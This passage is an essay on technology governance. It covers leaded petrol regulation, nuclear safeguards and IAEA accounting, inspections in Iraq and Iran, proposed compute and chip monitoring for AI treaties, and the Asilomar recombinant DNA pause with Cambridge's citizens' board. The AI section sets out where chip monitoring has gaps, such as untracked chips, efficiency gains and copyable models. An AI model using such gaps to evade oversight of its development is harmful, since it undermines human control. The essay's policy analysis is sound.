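Parson admits that this would weaken democratic control. It would move some power from elected bodies to technical ones, make it harder to hold regulators to account, and raise the question of how companies could challenge regulatory decisions. It would also overturn the presumption that research and new products may go ahead unless someone shows a strong reason against them.

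The history of leaded petrol partly supports this plan and also shows how it can fail. The EPA was a technical body with delegated powers, and it tightened its limits in steps, as Parson recommends. The 1925 committee also consisted of competent experts, from leading medical schools, but it allowed leaded petrol. It had seven months, an exposure estimate based on the manufacturer's data, and no power to make anyone continue the research. A technical body needs its own money and measurements as well as expertise.

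Genus and Stirling, writing in 2018, would leave less to experts. They argue that researchers on "responsible innovation", a movement to anticipate the effects of research and involve the public in it, often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his answer to it. They read him as making a case for accountability. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, they say, people should hold developers and governments to account for what anyone can check now, such as whether a project is open, reversible and proceeding in small steps, and whether the people it may affect have a say. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and didn't mind if they took sides. He worried more about unequal funding, secrecy and fields that a few people dominate. Genus and Stirling conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is "by democracy itself".

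This is a better diagnosis of the leaded petrol case than a lack of expertise. Patterson and Needleman were experts too, but they were also independent. However, Genus and Stirling concede that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over powerful companies. They also acknowledge that small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need large changes soon.

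Collingridge's later work, which Genus and Stirling quote, called for interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". A veto protects whatever is already happening. It would have let public health officials keep lead out of petrol in 1922, before sales began, but it would also have let Ethyl block the removal of lead in 1973.

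## How inspectors monitor nuclear material

In 1926 the US government's experts on leaded petrol asked for continued monitoring, but nobody carried it out. Governments thought of monitoring atomic energy almost at once. In November 1945, three months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy. Most people did not want to ban it outright, because they hoped for cheap power and new medical treatments. The common idea was to let every country develop atomic energy, have each promise not to build bombs, and send inspectors to check.

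Nuclear material is difficult to monitor because power stations and bombs depend on largely the same technology. Bombs need either plutonium, which forms in reactors that burn uranium, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

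In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to study how to control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency, and the others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. After seven weeks the consultants unanimously rejected relying on inspection. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

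### The case against relying on inspection

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. They found that inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know as much about each plant as the people running it. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and stop recognising new ways to cheat, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

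Barnard and colleagues thought the human difficulties were worse. By one estimate, guarding a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take 300 inspectors. They would have to read instruments, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. Host countries would resent them. Talented people would not want the job, because their motive would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". And as long as rival countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

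The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. The Authority would run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers and running small research reactors.

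Allowing only the Authority to mine uranium would have made the inspectors' job much easier. If countries may also mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to work out what the ore is for. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is in itself a "red light". The inspector needs to know only whose mine it is, just as the responder in Ashby's table needed to know only whether a disturbance was odd or even. The plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

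The Acheson-Lilienthal Report correctly predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move. It had classed some power reactors as safe because operators could "denature" the fuel by mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. But in 1962 the US government exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, a test it disclosed in 1977. The test showed that denaturing plutonium gives much less protection than the report had suggested.

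### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

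The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then negotiate about control, and the veto would stay. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs without any way to check that nobody else was building them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had left open when American production should stop, and acknowledged that any plan for international control would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly.

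In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin might well have refused any version of the plan, so its failure shows little about whether international ownership would have worked.

### How safeguards work

Governments ended up with an arrangement much closer to the one the consultants had rejected, in which countries own their plants and inspectors visit them. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that it stayed peaceful. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The treaty does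 not require safeguards in the five countries that had tested weapons before 1967. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA.

Safeguards are meant to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and to deter it from trying. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for waste, and for plutonium it is 8 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less. How soon inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

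| Material | Significant quantity | Standard time within which the IAEA aims to detect diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Safeguards start with a state declaring to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplying the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building, ideally during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go. Originally, states were normally expected to send designs at least 180 days before a plant received nuclear material. The current rule, called modified Code 3.1, requires designs as soon as a state decides to build.

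The operator then keeps accounts for the material, much as a bank does for money. At regular intervals the operator measures everything in the plant and calculates:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Inspectors check the accounts by weighing containers, measuring the radiation from the material, and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who comes and goes. If a container's seal is intact, its contents should be the same as at the last visit. Inspectors call this unbroken record from seals and cameras "continuity of knowledge," and it saves them from having to measure everything again at each visit.

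Some inspections are scheduled and others take place at short notice. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. In some states with little or no nuclear material, an old form of agreement limits checks so much that the IAEA no longer draws conclusions.

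### How much plutonium could go missing

Accounting works well for countable items, such as sealed fuel rods. It works less well in a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium and have to measure liquids in tanks and pipes. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant for, and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the yearly balance is 80 kg. The books will therefore rarely balance exactly, even if nobody steals anything.

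Inspectors must decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, and the errors follow a normal distribution, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would set it off only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg. That is 33 significant quantities. Someone who took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

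The plant would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of what it handles in a year, to detect a loss of 8 kg equally reliably. Closing the accounts more often helps inspectors detect sudden thefts. About 667 kg passes through the plant each month, so a 1 per cent uncertainty in a monthly balance is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, give a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly accounts are less useful for detecting gradual theft. If the errors in different months are independent, they partly cancel, and the detectable loss over a year is about 76 kg. If a faulty instrument gives the same error every month, the errors add up and the detectable loss is again 264 kg.

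The other measures are meant to close this gap by making it hard to remove plutonium unnoticed. Instruments continuously track the level and density of liquid in the tanks, so an unexpected transfer shows up within hours. Inspectors who checked the pipes during construction know where a hidden outlet could be, and cameras and radiation detectors cover the exits. At the largest plants, inspectors are present around the clock and have a laboratory on site. A thief would have to defeat several of these measures at once. But nobody can calculate an overall probability of detection as reliable as the accounting figure, because it would depend on the thief's skill.

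An accident in Britain shows how much material can leave its proper place without anyone noticing. A pipe broke at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, and acid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, collected on the floor of a sealed chamber. The operators found it in April 2005, probably eight months or more after the leak began. The chamber contained the plutonium, as designed, so none of it was available to a thief.

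### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All these measures apply to material that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported no problems with the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings on the same site.

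After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, and they found a programme that had employed thousands of people. It relied mainly on calutrons, which separate isotopes with huge magnets. The Manhattan Project had used them in the 1940s, the United States had since published much of the design, and foreign experts thought nobody would still use them. So inspectors can also miss a factory that uses a method they know well. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had even begun a crash effort to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish before the inspectors could raise the alarm.

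The IAEA had concentrated on whether countries' declarations were correct, and had done little to find out whether they were complete. In 1997 its member states approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, their factories for centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. Laboratories can find particles of enriched uranium in this dust long after the equipment is gone.

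About 140 states now have the protocol in force. It makes a nuclear programme much harder to hide, though it does not let inspectors search anywhere they like. In Iran, traces of uranium at undeclared sites led to a long investigation. The IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, using some undeclared material. The agency could not say whether that material was still outside safeguards.

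### Losing track of Iran's uranium

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors could still check its declared uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent by June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced such material. The stockpile contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and enriching uranium to 60 per cent is most of the work of bringing it to weapons grade.

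On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September 2025 to resume inspections lasted ten weeks. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

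In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, told its Board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at the attacked sites (IAEA, 2026). The agency had already reminded Iran in July 2025 that the one-month deadline for checking highly enriched uranium had passed (IAEA, 2025). Since then inspectors have relied partly on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

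By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, whose fuel is enriched to 4.5 per cent. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the IAEA Board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning.

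Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worries that information given to inspectors will leak, and objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Iran's fear of being targeted is reasonable, since its declared sites have been bombed, but the IAEA holds that the safeguards agreement remains binding and that Iran cannot suspend it.

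If the inspectors return, they will have to find the uranium and measure it all again, because new seals and cameras cannot show what happened to it while they were away. If some is missing, they may be unable to tell whether it is under the rubble or in a hidden store. They also have no record of how many centrifuges Iran has made since February 2021, when they lost access to the workshops.

### Knowing about a breach and stopping it

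The IAEA can report a breach but has no power to stop it. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and left the NPT in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after the monitoring had alerted other countries that something was wrong.

In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with the previous report on Iran, in 2006, after which the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China voted against the report, and either can veto any action by the Council. Baruch had foreseen that vetoes could block enforcement, but his solution was one reason the Soviet Union would not accept his plan.

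Military force does not solve the problem either. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, but they also ended the inspections that had shown where its enriched uranium was. Anyone who wants to prevent Iran from using that uranium now has less information than before the strikes.

Safeguards may still have deterred some governments from attempting a breach. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb, such as the cost or an ally's protection, so it is hard to say how much inspectors contributed. Inspections do little to deter a government that expects to be caught but to face no consequences.

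### Tracking the chips that train AI

Several researchers have proposed monitoring AI in a similar way. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Some AI disclosure laws already apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. Those laws rely mainly on developers to report the amount, whereas the proposals would let rival countries check one another.

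Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) considers less drastic rules, such as requiring safety tests before companies release a powerful model widely. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Much of the equipment did not exist when the paper was written.

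The steps for monitoring AI chips resemble nuclear safeguards. Countries would declare their data centres and chips, and inspectors would count them. Seals would show whether anyone had opened or moved the hardware. A chip could help to prove where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of that computer. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check what the chips have been doing. A developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots.

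Chips are easier to monitor than plutonium in some ways. They are separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly instead of estimating the contents of a tank. Silicon is common, but a few companies make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. An inspectorate could track chips from the factory, as Barnard and colleagues wanted to track uranium from the mine.

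But even a small gap in the count could matter. Suppose a country has 3 million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and inspectors lose track of 1 per cent of them. The missing 30,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 97 days. Chips sold before any register existed would be especially hard to trace, and developers might spread a run over several small sites.

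With AI, the amount that matters also changes. The IAEA can keep its figure of 8 kg for decades because the physics of plutonium stays the same, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take an eighth as much two years later, and fewer than 4,000 of the missing chips could train it in the same 97 days. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, which would mean monitoring more and more ordinary computing. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

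To set the limits, inspectors would need to understand the latest methods, as Barnard and colleagues said of atomic energy. Much of the expertise in AI is in private companies. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier. An inspectorate would have to compete with these companies for staff, and also persuade them to open their data centres while protecting their trade secrets.

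The biggest difference is that software can be copied. An accountant has some chance of noticing that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but someone who copies a trained model leaves the original and every chip in place. By counting chips, inspectors can detect a forbidden training run, but they cannot tell how many copies of the resulting model exist or who has them. They would therefore need to catch the run before it finished. In the example with 30,000 chips, they would have about three months, so a yearly inspection would be too late.

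## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Cambridge citizens' board

Unlike missing plutonium, a bacterium that escapes from a laboratory can multiply. In the early 1970s, biologists began to worry about what they might let out. They were learning to make recombinant DNA, using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms at particular points and then joining the pieces. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides and may make the protein that the DNA encodes. The technique had harmed nobody, but some of the scientists developing it asked for a pause.

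### The pause and the Asilomar conference

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a telephone call. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, during most of the controversy. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, rang Berg to object, and Berg postponed that step.

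Two years later, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues had joined two rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not policed themselves this way since 1939, when physicists tried to keep atomic data from the Germans.

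The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg invited about 90 American scientists and about 60 from twelve other countries. A few lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. Nobody represented the public. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed it.

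Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, examines who else was missing from the conference. One absentee was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained how people might misuse the technique. The conference left biological weapons out altogether. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that many people thought an international treaty had largely dealt with them. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was running a large secret biological weapons programme.

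The organisers also left out the genetic alteration of human beings, which had dominated public debate about the new biology a few years earlier. The historian Charles Weiner said that Asilomar focused "on the means, not the ends" (quoted on the website of the campaign group GMWatch, 2025). Berg had preferred from the start to discuss only health hazards. When he described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight about the ethics of genetic engineering, and he had little chance to talk about safety.

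Even on safety, the participants lacked some of the knowledge they needed, since most knew more about DNA than about epidemics. When one panel proposed strict rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked how many of its members had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end. On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen in court if a laboratory worker fell ill, and the organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. The participants approved it the next day, with four or five voting against it, including Watson.

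### Matching precautions to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. Its main idea was that precautions should match the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
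| Low | Putting DNA from a frog or fish into bacteria | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal or an animal virus into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could seriously harm people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory |

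Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to put off some experiments altogether. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms or with toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Unlike an air lock, which works only if people use it properly, a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory should die even if someone spills it. This kind of margin lets a fault end harmlessly even if nobody notices it in time. Berg and colleagues also wanted the strictest protection at the beginning, so that scientists could relax it as they learned more. They admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive".

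The day after the conference, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules. The full guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, named the levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and added a separate scale for weakened bacteria. At EK2, the second step on that scale, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory with the new DNA. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that the guidelines assigned a level to each type of experiment.

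NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), written mostly by biomedical researchers, governed only research that the agency supported. A university that broke the rules risked losing its grants, while a company with no grant could ignore them. The guidelines were therefore stronger than self-regulation but weaker than law.

### The hearings in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local paper, in a notice that described renovating space for research but did not mention recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected to the plan and invited a city councillor to watch the university debate it (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). A cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

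Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problems. But he also represented people in industrial East Cambridge who were used to factories being run without regard for their health, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. He called a hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because he and most of the audience were not scientists and could not follow the abbreviations.

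He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health was asked how he would feel if it were in his own town, he said he would sympathise with the mayor. To make the point that Cambridge was in no special danger, the chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee had earlier told a reporter that visitors came to Harvard from everywhere, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world".

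After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by people following the dispute closely, says it covered only experiments at P3 and P4. The council later extended it by three months, and then by another 30 days. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

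### The citizens' board

Sullivan considered two other kinds of board before settling on one made up of local citizens. He explained in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) that a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have left the two camps competing for the neutral members. The other option was a board of biologists, but the issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed, and he thought it would be very hard to find qualified ones who had not already made up their minds.

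He appointed residents from different parts of the city, including a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious-disease doctor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. They were not a random sample, and not all of them were neutral. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who later wrote a history of the controversy, was close to Science for the People. But Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that no member had experience in biological research.

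The board had to decide whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. It could hire consultants, obtain laboratory plans and ask the biohazards committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for their reports. The members met twice a week for about four months and ran the inquiry like a jury. They heard scientists on both sides and, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, cross-examined them. Their test was whether the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

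In December 1976 the members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead at P3, under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. They thought scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves. They also saw an advantage in being outsiders, because the possibility that universities might lose grants or researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations", whereas scientists on such a panel might have sympathized with their colleagues. They considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their task.

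In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton reported for Harvard's student newspaper that scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board's members had educated themselves very successfully. Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed but objected to one of the conditions. The board, following a University of Michigan study, wanted every P3 experiment to use EK2 bacteria, and Meselson thought this combination would be safe enough even for experiments that belonged in a P4 laboratory. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and that the precaution would be only a small burden on researchers.

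### What the city added to the federal rules

On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes another councillor, Barbara Ackermann, giving a practical reason not to ban the work. If scientists could not do it in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

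Most importantly, the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines law for everyone in the city, including companies. A violator could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The fine was trivial for Harvard, so closure was the serious penalty. The ordinance also banned any experiment that the NIH thought needed more than P3 containment with EK2 bacteria.

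Cambridge also added requirements that institutions write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, test their bacteria for purity and antibiotic resistance, and try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Institutions had to investigate any unusual illness among those workers and report it to the city. The NIH already required each institution to have a biohazards committee, and Cambridge added a technicians' representative and at least one city-approved outsider. A new city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. If the NIH relaxed its containment rules, this committee had to approve the affected experiments before they could go ahead at the lower containment level.

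These rules hindered some research. Scheffler reports that the virologist David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT that Cambridge forbade some work he wanted to do that the NIH rules allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere while their laboratory was under construction, and one of them, Walter Gilbert, did important experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain. Cambridge's health commissioner had little sympathy. He thought that if safe enough organisms did not exist, the rules gave scientists a reason to create them.

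In 1978 the city council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another measure, and by 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory in the city. Biogen could have taken advantage of the repeal, but it worked with the city on new rules, which the council passed in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

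Biogen needed to be near MIT and Harvard, and was more worried about unpredictable rules than strict ones. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. After two hundred residents came to discuss the plan and the city considered a ban, the company gave up on the site. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Universities and investors probably mattered more to that growth than the ordinances did, but the ordinances did not prevent it.

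### Guardianship and democracy

The board's work bears on an old argument about who should decide technical questions. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that democracy's main rival is guardianship, or rule by those who know. Plato was its most famous defender. Guardianship looks most attractive for subjects few citizens understand, such as nuclear strategy, and Dahl thought Americans had in effect already left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians.

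Dahl objected that ruling well requires moral as well as technical knowledge. A physicist may be able to estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but physics cannot establish how many deaths a government may threaten in order to prevent a war. There is also no science of right and wrong that other experts could master. Most important decisions involve both technical and moral questions, so leaving a decision to technical experts means letting them settle moral questions they have no special qualification to answer.

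Dahl also thought that experts' technical judgements were less reliable than they looked. Nuclear strategists, for example, had no war between two nuclear powers to learn from. Guardians would also have to want the public good as well as know how to achieve it, and power would tempt them to serve themselves. He accepted that citizens should delegate many decisions to experts, provided citizens could still take those decisions back.

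Recombinant DNA in 1976 fits much of this description. Scientists disagreed about the hazard, had little evidence about it, and wanted to do the research. The dispute over EK2 bacteria also shows how a technical decision can depend on values. Meselson and Hayes could have agreed on every fact about a P3 laboratory and still disagreed about how much extra safety was worth the trouble. The people who would bear the risk had at least as good a claim to decide that as the people who would do the experiments.

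The board is good evidence that lay people can learn enough about a technical dispute to reach a decision that experts on both sides respect. But the city had asked it mainly about danger to health, a kind of question that a defender of guardianship would leave to experts. The board declined to consider whether anyone should redesign living things at all. So the case supports Dahl's confidence in ordinary citizens more than his main argument, that citizens should decide questions of value. A defender of guardianship could add that the board mostly endorsed rules that experts had written, and took several of its improvements from other expert committees. Cambridge Day also reports that the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case, though it adds that the existing data supported them.

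It is unclear from one city's experience whether a citizens' board would work as well elsewhere or for other technologies. Cambridge had eminent biologists on both sides within walking distance, so the board could hear good arguments against whatever it was inclined to believe. Most towns could not arrange that. The evidence was also public, and the moratorium gave the members time to study it, whereas nuclear strategy is largely secret and a president might have minutes to decide whether to launch. Nobody gave a second board the same evidence, so we can't tell how much the verdict depended on the eight or nine people Sullivan chose.

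Dahl later proposed, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), that about a thousand citizens chosen at random spend perhaps a year on an issue. Several governments and companies have since tried smaller deliberative forums on AI. The Cambridge board also had power over only one city. If Ackermann was right about the basements in Belmont, a ban might have moved the research elsewhere without making Cambridge much safer.

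### Verdicts on Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible restraint. Berg defended the pause in a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*: "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." The evidence for this view is that competitive scientists put off experiments they wanted to do, without knowing whether the danger was real, and accepted rules that made much of their work slower and more expensive.

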